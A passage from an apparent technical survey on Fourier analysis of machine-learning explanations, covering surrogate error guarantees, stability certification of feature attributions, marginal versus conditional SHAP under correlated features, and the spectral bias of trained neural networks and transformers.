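van Doornmalen and colleagues determined how many runs this guarantee takes. They were interested in people who search a surrogate for the input with the best output, because such a search may find an input where the surrogate is wrong. The removal test involves a search of this kind. Butler and colleagues use integer programming to find the features whose removal would change the surrogate's output most.

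The table shows how the number of runs grows for functions with values between −1 and 1, with the degree and permitted error fixed. It omits constant factors throughout, and logarithmic factors only for sparse functions without noise.

| function | exact outputs | noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| degree at most d | nᵈ | nᵈ⁺¹ |
| at most s nonzero coefficients, with s ≤ n | ns | ns² |

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili proved that, at fixed degree, a number of examples proportional to log n is enough for a small average error, where n is the number of features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 multiplies log n by 1.5, but at degree 3 it multiplies the number of runs needed for accuracy at every input by about 1,000.

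The proof for exact outputs uses the fact that each run gives one linear equation for the function's coefficients. With fewer runs than coefficients, some nonzero function h of degree at most d equals 0 on every input tried. We can scale h so that its largest absolute value is 1. Then h and −h produce the same outputs in all the runs, but at some input one equals 1 and the other −1, so any surrogate is off by at least 1 there for at least one of them. Methods that choose inputs at random and may occasionally fail still need at least half as many runs as there are coefficients.

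Noise adds a factor of n because the guarantee has to hold at 2ⁿ inputs at once. Each input can have a failure probability of only about δ/2ⁿ, and getting it that low multiplies the number of runs by roughly n. Suppose the degree is 3, there are 100 features, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst wants every error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula in the proof then gives about 49 million runs.

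For sparse functions, errors in the s coefficients can add up at some input, so each coefficient has to be accurate to within about ε/s. This takes on the order of s²/ε² runs, and achieving that accuracy for all 2ⁿ possible sets adds a factor of n. Van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid these factors. Their own method for noisy sparse functions estimates all 2ⁿ coefficients and keeps the s largest, so it needs few runs but an impractical amount of computing time.

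To show why a low average error is not enough, they give the example of a model that returns the average of its n features. Their surrogate equals the model's output minus ε/√n times the sum of the features. Its root-mean-square error is only ε, but for large n all its weights are negative, so its output is highest on the input where the model's output is lowest. However, its R² is 1 − nε², which is negative whenever the weights are, so an analyst who measured R² would have rejected it. The surrogate for the text with the quotation is more worrying because it passes that test.

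That text also falls outside the guarantees, since its value function has degree 20 and more than a million nonzero coefficients. The guarantees require all coefficients above a low degree, or all but a few coefficients overall, to be exactly zero. SPEX assumes only that most are close to zero, and many tiny coefficients can still add up to a large error at one input.

### Testing the surrogate near the decision

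An analyst explaining one decision can measure the surrogate's error at that input and at nearby inputs, such as the same text with one or two words masked. The input itself needs no new model runs, because the model's output is already known. For a 256-word text, masking each word in turn takes 256 runs, and masking every pair takes 32,640.

Random masks that remove only a few words are also useful. If each word of the text with the quotation is masked with probability 5% instead of 50%, the whole quotation stays unmasked in 36% of masks, and the R² of the surrogate z₁ falls from 0.999996 to about −0.29.

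*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments. It measures a surrogate's skill by how much the surrogate improves on a simple reference predictor, much as R² compares a surrogate with a constant. In one experiment, skill was markedly lower near the input being explained than across the whole test neighbourhood. The paper recommends keeping the overall score but also checking the surrogate at the input itself and in any region that matters for the explanation's intended use.

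*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find how far from an input an explanation can be trusted. The method queries the model to look for the largest cube around the input in which the explanation meets a chosen standard of accuracy with high probability. An analyst can then reuse the explanation for similar inputs that fall inside the cube.

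### Certifying stability by sampling

Some explanations only name a set of features that are supposed to be enough for the prediction, such as the quarter with the highest attribution scores, without predicting the model's score. Such an explanation is suspect if revealing a little more of the input changes the prediction. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph from which a vision model still recognised a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more small patches changed the prediction to a coral reef.

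Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how common such changes are. They first run the model with all but the selected features masked. They then reveal a set of masked features, drawn uniformly from all sets of at most r, and check whether the prediction stays the same. The probability that it does is the stability rate τᵣ. If no such set changes the prediction, the explanation is hard-stable at radius r.

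The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates this rate from a random sample. The sample bound given earlier for influence applies here too, so 150 samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, regardless of r and the number of input features.

Checking every set takes much more computation. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, leaving 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the hidden patches.

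A shorter version of the test needs 22 samples. If more than 10% of the possible sets changed the prediction, the chance that all 22 samples left it unchanged would be less than 10%. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but passing the test still allows up to 10% of the sets to change the prediction.

### Smoothing

Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong introduced an earlier method, MuS, in 2023. It gives a guarantee for every set of at most r features, but only after replacing the model with a smoothed version. The smoothed model averages the original model's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can change the probability of any class by at most λ. The prediction cannot change until the probabilities of the top two classes are equal, so the certified radius is the difference between those probabilities divided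 by 2λ.

This radius is at most 1/(2λ). To certify three additional patches, λ can be at most ⅙, so the original model receives no more than a sixth of the available patches on average. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which is less accurate.

The effect of smoothing is easiest to see in the Möbius coefficients. An AND of the features in T remains after a random mask only if the mask keeps all of them, so smoothing multiplies m(T) by λ^|T|. In the Fourier expansion, smoothing instead moves part of each coefficient to smaller sets. For the film review, the Möbius coefficients are 1, −2, −4 and 8. With λ = 0.9, they become 1, −1.8, −3.6 and 6.48, and the score of the full sentence falls from 3 to 2.08. With λ = ½, the score falls to 0, and the smoothed model no longer classifies the review as positive.

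Jin and colleagues use these coefficients to argue that mild smoothing improves stability. They show that the stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ, where γ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary and Q is a weighted sum of the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients. Smoothing raises this lower bound to 1 − λQ/γ.

The proof has a gap because Q includes only sets made up entirely of hidden features. If the model is an AND of two features and the explanation selects only the first, Q is 0 and the bound implies perfect stability, but revealing the second feature changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding the sets that combine hidden and selected features to Q repairs the proof, since smoothing shrinks their coefficients by at least the same factor.

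A more serious limitation is that the theorem keeps γ fixed, although smoothing also moves scores towards the decision boundary, as it did in the film review. The theorem also shows only that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate, and the rate itself may not rise. The case for mild smoothing therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Results for images and tweets

Jin and colleagues tested three vision models on 2,000 images and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. For the vision models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were the most stable, followed by those from two gradient-based methods, and all four were more stable than random selections. For RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart, so a high stability rate is little evidence that a method chose the right words.

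SCA gave informative results at much larger radii than MuS, but its guarantee is weaker because it allows some exceptions. MuS was sometimes competitive for RoBERTa at small radii, but only with λ = 0.125, where each word had a one in eight chance of being kept.

Smoothing with λ of at least 0.5 generally improved stability and had only a small effect on accuracy. The two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, gained the most stability. RoBERTa and the Vision Transformer lost accuracy more gradually as smoothing increased, probably because their training included random masking.

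### What a high stability rate can miss

The stability rate compares predictions with the one the model makes from the explanation alone, which may differ from its decision on the full text. Suppose the model that recognises the quotation answers "yes" if its score is above 2. It answers "yes" for the full text but "no" when only the word outside the quotation is kept, and the answer stays "no" until all 20 words of the quotation are revealed. This one-word explanation is therefore hard-stable up to radius 19, even though it produces the opposite of the model's original decision. An analyst can rule this out by running the model once on the selected features alone and checking that it gives the original decision.

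A high stability rate can also be trivial. An explanation that includes the whole input is perfectly stable because no features are left to reveal. Stability is informative only for small explanations, and finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is a separate, harder problem.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they mask features and how many they select, and that statistical guarantees may not be enough when the stakes are high. Like R², the stability rate is an average and can hide a decisive feature. Suppose revealing one particular patch out of the 147 hidden ones always changes the prediction. A random set of up to three patches includes it about 2% of the time, so the stability rate at radius 3 can still be about 98%. Revealing the hidden patches one at a time would find it in at most 147 runs, about as many as SCA uses to estimate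 the rate.

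## What changes when inputs are not uniformly distributed

A model function's Fourier coefficients and influences are averages over applicants, whose distribution the analyst usually cannot choose, unlike the masks that R² and the stability rate average over. Most calculations so far have used the uniform distribution, and a different distribution changes the results even if the model stays the same.

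Suppose each of the three conditions in the loan rule holds independently for 90% of applicants. The rule then approves 97.2% of them, and each condition is pivotal for 18% of applicants, compared with 50% under uniform inputs. The R² of the surrogate ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ falls from 0.75 to −1.3 because its mean squared error is still ¼, but the variance of the decision has fallen from 1 to 0.109.

### How little of the cube real data occupy

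The uniform distribution is especially unrealistic for features with more than two values. Analysts usually convert such a feature to bits by one-hot encoding, which gives each value its own bit and sets exactly one to "yes". A form with ten questions and four possible answers to each becomes 40 bits. Of the 2⁴⁰ patterns these bits can take, only 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰, about one in a million, give exactly one answer to every question. If an analyst measures R² on 10,000 uniformly random patterns, there is a 99% chance that none of them describes a possible applicant.

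Masking causes a similar problem. If a masked bit counts as "no", a random mask of one applicant's 40 bits produces a valid form only if it keeps all ten "yes" bits, which happens for one in 1,024 masks. The analyst can instead mask all four bits of a question together and fill in another applicant's answer. Every question then has one answer, but the combination may be impossible, such as an age of 19 with 30 years of employment.

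Real datasets contain only a small fraction of the input patterns their encoding allows. The mushroom dataset that Ferrere and colleagues used has 8,124 rows, each encoded as 116 bits, so it contains about one in 10³¹ of the possible patterns.

### Biased parities for independent features

If the features are independent but unbalanced, rescaling them restores the main properties of the Fourier expansion. Let μᵢ be the average of xᵢ, so that its variance is 1 − μᵢ². Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, use the standard biased parity functions:

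χ_{S,μ}(x) = ∏_{i∈S} (xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(1 − μᵢ²)

Each factor has mean 0 and variance 1, so the products for different sets are uncorrelated. A coefficient is again the average of f times the corresponding product, and Parseval's identity still holds. When every μᵢ is 0, the products are the ordinary parity functions.

If 90% of applicants meet each condition of the loan rule, every μᵢ is 0.8 and xᵢ = 0.8 + 0.6uᵢ, where uᵢ is the rescaled feature. Substituting this into the rule gives

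f = 0.944 + 0.108(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − 0.144(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) − 0.108u₁u₂u₃

The pairs had coefficient 0 under uniform inputs, but they now account for 57% of the variance. The single features account for 32%, so no surrogate that adds up separate feature effects can have an R² above 0.32. Most applicants meet all three conditions and would be refused if they failed two but not if they failed only one, so the conditions interact.

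To get a feature's influence, we sum the squared coefficients of the sets that contain it and divide by 1 − μᵢ². For steady income, this gives 0.0648/0.36 = 0.18, as before. Switching to biased parities leaves the degree unchanged but can make a sparse spectrum dense. For example, the parity of ten features has one nonzero coefficient under uniform inputs, but 1,024 if all ten features are biased.

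### Features with several values and the stability of SHAP

*SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) extends this construction to independent features with any number of values. A feature with m values gets m basis functions: the constant 1 and m − 1 uncorrelated functions with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying one function from each feature gives a basis function for the whole input. The form with ten questions has 4¹⁰ of these products, the same as the number of valid ways to answer it, so the impossible bit patterns are no longer included.

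If masked features take independent random values, SHAP still divides each term equally among its features, as it does for uniform bits. Morales uses this to bound the effect of leaving terms out. If a surrogate omits some terms and has a root-mean-square error of r, the SHAP value of feature i changes by at most

r · √(Σ_k Ψ_k(x)²/d_k²)

The sum runs over the omitted terms that involve feature i. Ψ_k(x) is the value of the basis function at the input being explained, and d_k is the number of features in that function.

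With 100 uniformly random bits and a surrogate that keeps only terms of up to three features, the square root is about 1.6 × 10¹³, so r would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to guarantee that each SHAP value is within 0.1. The bound is therefore useful only if the model has few terms beyond those in the surrogate. It is also weaker for unusual inputs. If 1% of applicants answer "yes" to a question, the basis function for that question is about 10 for those applicants, and a term with three such answers is close to 1,000.

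Morales tested the method on a neural network trained to predict strokes from the records of 4,795 patients, using terms of up to three features. Its SHAP values broadly agreed with KernelSHAP's. Once the expansion had been computed, the method took 1 to 3 milliseconds for each of eight age groups, while KernelSHAP took 475 to 623 seconds. In the three youngest groups, both methods ranked marital status as the most influential feature, although nobody in those groups had had a stroke. Morales attributes this partly to the near-perfect correlation between marital status and age, two features that the theory assumes are independent.

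### The Hoeffding decomposition for dependent features

Wassily Hoeffding introduced a more general expansion in 1948, known as the Hoeffding decomposition or functional ANOVA. It writes f as a sum of components f_S, each of which depends only on the features in S. For independent features, conditional averages give the components directly:

f_S(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} E[f | x_T]

For uniformly random bits, f_S is f̂(S)χ_S, so the Fourier expansion is a special case.

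If the features are dependent, the components generally cannot all be uncorrelated. Charles Stone and Giles Hooker therefore imposed a weaker condition, called hierarchical orthogonality. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) explains that two components must be uncorrelated only if one of their feature sets contains the other. The component for a pair is then uncorrelated with any function of either feature alone, but the components for the two single features may be correlated with each other. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that the decomposition exists and is unique if, whenever the features are split into two groups, the probability of any combination is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent.

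Calculating this decomposition is difficult in general, but Ferrere and colleagues found explicit basis functions for bits. They divide each parity by a probability:

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x)/(2^|S| p_S(x))

Here p_S(x) is the probability that a random input matches x on every feature in S. If T is a strict subset of S, the average of ψ_Sψ_T over the inputs is 0. In this average, the probability of each pattern on S cancels the p_S in the denominator. For each fixed pattern on T, this leaves a sum of the parity of the features in S but not in T, taken over all their values. That sum is 0 because +1 and −1 occur equally often. If all 2ⁿ patterns have positive probability, every function has exactly one expansion in these basis functions. For independent features, each ψ_S is a constant multiple of the biased parity.

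Suppose two features are each "yes" half the time and agree for 90% of applicants. Then ψ₁ = x₁ and ψ₂ = x₂, and their correlation is 0.8. The scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have squared coefficients that sum to 2, but their variances are 3.6 and 0.4. Parseval's identity therefore fails, and the analyst can no longer work out R² from the coefficients a surrogate keeps. The analyst also can't estimate each coefficient separately from a simple average, because the coefficients together solve a system of linear equations.

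If a model ignores a feature, its Fourier expansion still has no terms containing that feature, even when the feature is closely correlated with others. This holds because the expansion is unique, but it is unique only if every input pattern can occur, and one-hot encoding always rules some patterns out. The mushroom dataset has 8,124 rows, so at most 8,124 functions can be linearly independent on it, while 116 bits have 2¹¹⁶ basis functions. Infinitely many expansions therefore match the model on all the data.

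Ferrere and colleagues choose among these expansions with the elastic net, a regression that penalises the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients. They call this a heuristic and acknowledge that nobody has found a canonical choice. The elastic net does not preserve hierarchical orthogonality in general, although they say it does. For example, if two balanced features always agree, ψ₁₂ equals ½ on every input that occurs, so it is not orthogonal to the constant.

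### How well small expansions fit real data

Ferrere and colleagues fitted two types of expansion to models trained on six datasets, one with only single features and one with single features and pairs. The table shows the R² of each expansion, measured over the dataset.

| dataset | bits | rows | terms | R², tree model | R², neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea (protein) | 13 | 8,192 | up to pairs | 0.93 | 0.93 |
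| chess endgames | 35 | 3,196 | single | 0.90 | – |
| SGEMM (graphics processor) | 40 | 241,600 | up to pairs | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GB1 (protein) | 80 | 149,361 | up to pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| mushrooms | 116 | 8,124 | single | 1.00 | – |
| avGFP (protein) | 233 | 54,025 | single | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The slowest fit took about two minutes on a laptop. The R² values come from the same data as the fits, but every fit had far more rows than terms, so overfitting is probably minor. On GB1, the fitted expansion leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

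For the tree models, the top features and their scores were close to those from TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees. For the neural networks, the main comparison with SHAP used only one input from each dataset. The Entacmaea dataset contains every possible pattern exactly once, so its distribution is uniform and theory already predicts close agreement. On the other datasets, many expansions fit the same data, so agreement with SHAP does not show that either method has found the features the model uses.

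### Two features that always agree

Suppose in a lender's records, every applicant with a steady income (x₁) also has a payroll account (x₂), and nobody else has one. Half the applicants have both. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output for every applicant on record but have different Fourier expansions.

The usual form of SHAP, called marginal SHAP, fills in a masked feature from the whole dataset, regardless of the kept features. Conditional SHAP draws the value only from records that match the kept features. The table gives both sets of SHAP values for an applicant who has a steady income and a payroll account.

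| model | coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | output for x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1 | marginal SHAP | conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | +1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| average | ½, ½ | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

No one can distinguish these models using only logged decisions on such applicants, however many there are. The elastic net does not solve this problem, because it gives both features equal coefficients whichever one the model uses. Its penalty on absolute values is the same for all three expansions, but its penalty on squares is lowest for the average.

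An analyst with query access can tell the three models apart by submitting a single applicant with a steady income and no payroll account. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should consider what a model does with an applicant who never occurs.

### Should an explanation follow the model off the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the correct one. Their example is a model that copies the first of two bits that always agree, so the second bit has no effect on the output. A model is a computer program, and its inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a chosen value and average the output over the usual distribution of the other inputs, which gives the marginal average. This argument requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

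Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x₂ because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, even though the program never uses x₂. The Shapley axioms allow this because they apply to the value function, which depends on x₂ if the analyst uses x₂ to infer x₁.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for explaining models using only inputs that resemble the data. If two models agree on all the data, each real person gets the same prediction from either one, but marginal SHAP can still explain the models differently. A developer can use this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex a value of zero in the second version, while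 conditional SHAP explained both versions similarly.

Frye and colleagues also object that marginal SHAP runs a model on inputs unlike any in its training data, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. They tested this with artificial data in which 1% of the points were outliers because five of their 20 features broke the usual pattern. A model identified every outlier correctly, but marginal SHAP failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP had combined features from different points, which created new outliers that distorted its averages.

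Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a logistic regression model on loan data and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when features were ranked by marginal rather than conditional SHAP values. But the test was bound to favor marginal values, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average.

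A second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than marginal SHAP when the model was a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP when applied to a model that spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours.

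An auditor needs marginal SHAP to find out whether changing the recorded sex would change a decision, and the zero in the census experiment was the correct answer to that question. Finding out whether the predictions still carry information about sex requires conditional SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

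The choice between marginal and conditional values often depends on software defaults. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP tools default to marginal values. Conditional values are harder to estimate because, with many features, few records match the values of the features that are kept. The "conditional" label can also be unreliable. Ferrere and colleagues describe one setting of TreeSHAP as exactly conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's values roughly followed the marginal ones. Analysts may also prefer simplicity. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that replaces every masked feature independently, which produces even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP.

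### Why the distribution changes what can be learned

The distribution also affects how hard it is to find a model's relevant features from random examples. If the features are independent, a parity's coefficient on its feature i is √(1 − μᵢ²) times the product of the averages of its other features, where μᵢ is the average of feature i. This coefficient is 0 under uniform inputs but usually nonzero under biased ones.

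Suppose a model computes the parity of ten out of 100 features, and each feature is "yes" for 75% of applicants. Each of the ten relevant features has a coefficient of about 0.0017 in absolute value, and the other features have coefficients of 0. Telling them apart takes about 17 million examples, but the analyst calculates only 100 averages instead of checking 17 trillion possible sets of ten features. The method still works if a quarter of the outputs are wrong, but it needs about four times as many examples.

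Cornacchia and colleagues generalise this to all k-juntas, which they call sparse functions because they depend on few features. They draw each feature's average at random between −η and η. With high probability, every relevant feature then has a single-feature coefficient of at least about η^{k−1} times the square root of its influence. For fixed k and η, they prove that a two-layer neural network can learn any such function from about n² examples. Under uniform inputs, this kind of training needs about n^{k−1} examples in the worst case.

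The feature averages μ have to be random because no fixed choice makes every function easy to learn. For any fixed μ, the biased parity of k features is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than k of them. That parity is hard to learn only because it is defined using the distribution's exact averages, and a small random shift in those averages makes it correlate with functions of fewer features.

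Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ with 50 features. Under uniform inputs, the error fell quickly at first and then stalled, because x₁ is the only single feature with a nonzero coefficient. As η increased to 0.5, the plateaus disappeared and training sped up.

Correlated features require another method, because a feature the model ignores can be correlated with its output through a feature it uses. If a model uses only steady income, and 90% of applicants have either both a steady income and a payroll account or neither, having an account has a correlation of 0.8 with the decision. But among applicants with a steady income, it has no correlation with the decision.

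Chandrasekaran and Klivans use this idea for Markov random fields, which are distributions described by a graph in which each feature is independent of all the others given its neighbours' values. Their algorithm groups the examples by the values of a feature's neighbours and measures the feature's correlation with the output within each group. An irrelevant feature has zero correlation in every group. If the distribution includes a small random change to each feature's bias, a relevant feature has, with high probability, a detectable correlation in at least one group.

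The algorithm learns juntas of up to about log n features exactly and in polynomial time if each feature has at most about log n neighbours in the graph and the dependence between features is not too strong. An analyst who does not know the graph can learn it from the inputs with existing methods and reuse it for other models on the same population. The theorem requires that each feature can take either value whatever the values of the others, which excludes one-hot bits and features that always agree.

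## What measured spectra of neural networks show

The efficient methods in earlier sections need a spectrum with low degree, few large coefficients, or both. Shallow decision trees always have such a spectrum. A large enough neural network can represent any function of n bits, including the parity of all of them, so researchers have to measure whether trained networks have one. Computing an exact spectrum requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ inputs, so they have mostly studied small networks on few bits. For larger inputs, they estimate summary quantities such as total influence from samples.

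### Networks before training

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave small networks random weights, converted their outputs to yes/no decisions, and found that a few simple functions came up far more often than the rest. Yang and Salman repeated the experiment in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), using 10,000 random networks on 7 bits, each with two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 2¹²⁸ yes/no functions of 7 bits, so 10,000 functions drawn uniformly would almost certainly all be different. With ReLU neurons, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, a single function made up more than 10% of the sample. With large random weights and erf neurons, which have an S-shaped response, no function came up twice.

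The difference comes from the spectrum. As the layers of a random network get wider, its Fourier coefficients approach independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and a variance μ_k that depends only on the size k of the feature set. For the ReLU networks, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the expected weight, so most of these networks compute nearly constant functions. Erf networks without biases have no even-degree terms, because flipping every input bit flips the sign of the output.

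Yang and Salman prove that the variances never increase with degree if even and odd degrees are considered separately:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

This is only a weak bias towards simple functions, because the variances may all be equal and there are more medium-sized sets than small ones. In erf networks with 32 layers and large weights, all the odd-degree variances are equal. Of the 64 odd-sized sets of 7 features, 35 are triples, so triples have 55% of the expected Fourier weight and single features only 11%. When its output is converted to yes/no, such a network is a uniformly random choice among all functions whose output flips when every input bit flips.

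In theory, the share of the weight at each fixed degree in wide networks approaches a constant as the number of features grows. That weight is spread over more and more sets, so each coefficient shrinks. If triples account for 10% of the variance in a random network with 100 features, their weight is spread over 161,700 coefficients with a typical size of 0.0008 standard deviations. A random network can therefore have low degree without being sparse.

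These early results describe untrained networks. Training can change the spectrum completely.

### Which terms networks learn first

In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias* (2023), Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause tracked exact spectra during training. Each target function took 10 bits as input and had five parity terms, one of each degree from 1 to 5, with coefficients of equal magnitude. They trained a five-layer network on 200 random examples and calculated all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients after each pass through the data. They averaged the results over 125 runs with different targets, samples and starting weights.

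The network learned the low-degree terms first and never learned the high-degree ones. Each term accounts for a fifth of the target's variance, so a network that misses the terms of degree 4 and 5 cannot have an R² above 0.6. The network also learned two- and three-variable terms that were not in the target. Its error on degrees 2 and 3 fell at first, then rose as these false terms grew.

The 200 examples contained enough information to learn all five terms, since the same kind of network learned them when Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute values of all the coefficients. This penalty requires the network's output on every input at each training step, which is infeasible above about 20 bits. They also developed HashWH, a version that needs less computation. It groups the coefficients into random bins, much as SPEX does, and penalises the absolute value of each bin's sum.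 For targets with 25 terms on 25, 50 and 100 bits, HashWH predicted new inputs better than ordinary training at every sample size.

It also did better on nearly all training sets drawn from the three protein datasets and the graphics processor dataset that Gorji and colleagues later used to test FourierSHAP. In one of the protein datasets, Entacmaea, terms of degree 3 and 4 have about as much weight as single features. On this dataset and the graphics processor one, they fitted a sparse expansion and then removed terms from it. Removing the smallest terms reduced accuracy less than removing those of highest degree, so size is a better guide than degree to which terms an explanation should keep.

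These results are mixed for an analyst. A low-degree surrogate may describe such a network well, but the network has many small low-degree terms that the target lacks, so its spectrum is less sparse. The surrogate also describes what the network learned, which may differ from the pattern in the data.

The loan rule shows how large that difference can be. Suppose every applicant in the training data has low debt, so x₃ is always +1. The rule then equals ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ on the training data, but a network could also fit the data with ½x₃ instead of ½ and −½x₁x₂x₃ instead of −½x₁x₂. If the network learns the lower-degree version of both terms, it ignores debt and approves anyone who meets either of the other conditions, which is wrong for two of the eight possible applicants. An analyst would correctly find that debt has no influence on the network, although it has influence ½ in the lender's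 rule.

Abbe and colleagues observed this behaviour in 2022 by measuring individual coefficients during training. Their target function took 11 bits. Three of the bits selected a window of up to three others, and the output was the majority value in that window. When one bit was frozen during training, an ordinary layered network and a transformer mostly learned the version of each term that omitted that bit. MLP-Mixer, an architecture designed for images, had a weaker bias towards omitting it. It learned the constant and the frozen bit, which the training data could not distinguish, to the same extent. In linear networks, the bias grew stronger with more layers or smaller starting weights.

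Zhang, Chen and Chen build on this bias in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025). They assume that networks minimise degree and prove that, under this and further conditions, training on many tasks recovers the hidden variables behind the data. The MLP-Mixer result suggests that the assumption does not hold equally well for every architecture.

### Sensitivity of transformers

Most studies of transformers, the architecture of current language models, measure sensitivity instead of the full spectrum. Sensitivity here is the total influence divided by the number of features. It equals the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the decision. A parity of all the features has sensitivity 1, and a random function has sensitivity close to ½.

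Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. They mainly used 20-bit inputs and estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 chosen at random. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the starting weights normally used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers had the lower average.

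Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels, using 20 datasets and 100 runs for each type of model. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers had much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs by the time they fitted every label. Sensitivity also rose during training on two datasets of film reviews, where the researchers used a version of the measure extended to text.

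Two later studies support this. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input positions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, which makes training favour less sensitive functions. Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers were less sensitive than several other architectures on images and text.

Low sensitivity can be a disadvantage when the training data contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped each input bit with probability p during training, kept the labels from the original inputs, and tested whether the networks had learned the original rule. The best prediction from a noisy input is the sign of a damped version of that rule, in which the coefficient of each set S is multiplied by (1 − 2p)^|S|.

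Suppose a loan has ten required conditions, and each recorded answer is wrong with independent probability p. If an applicant's recorded answers are all "yes", the true answers are all "yes" with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is below ½ when p is above 6.7%. Above that error rate, a network that minimises its training error should refuse everyone, and a spectral analysis would find a constant function, however complicated the lender's original rule was.

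Odd-sized majorities and parities are exceptions, because the best predictor for noisy inputs is the original rule. Transformers learned these rules well. For majorities of three or five bits out of 20 to 50, the median transformer in 300 runs beat the best LSTM at modest noise levels. But on 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits, transformers usually failed to learn the original rule, even though their predictions on noisy inputs were close to the best possible.

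The simpler rule also fits the noisy data better, so this failure alone does not show that transformers favour simple functions. To test this, Peters and colleagues built a case in which a simple and a complicated rule fit almost equally well. Transformers converged on the simple rule, and learned the original, complicated one only when an extra training term rewarded sensitivity by the right amount. The experiments used independent errors and uniformly random inputs, and many of the effects appear only with more noise than natural datasets may contain.

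### Parities that networks do learn

A bias toward low degree during training does not limit the degree of the finished network. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned the parity of four bits out of 40, a function whose Fourier weight is all at degree 4. Peters and colleagues found that some transformers learned such a parity on 20-bit inputs even with noisy features.

Boaz Barak and colleagues explained in 2022 how gradient descent, the standard training method, can find a small parity. Pavlov (2026) summarises their account in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* as a "Fourier gap", in which training gradually strengthens the right features but accuracy doesn't improve until it suddenly jumps.

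The gap can be seen arising in a single ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron starts with equal weights on 21 features, so it is active when most of them are +1, and the target χ_S(x) is the parity of four of them. The first training step changes the weight on feature i in proportion to the average of χ_S(x)xᵢ, where inputs that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. If feature i is one of the four relevant features, xᵢ cancels and the product is a parity of three features. Otherwise, it is a parity of five. The parity of three has a correlation of 0.0093 in absolute value with the majority of the 21 features, and the parity of five has 0.0016, so the relevant weights change almost six times as much as the others.

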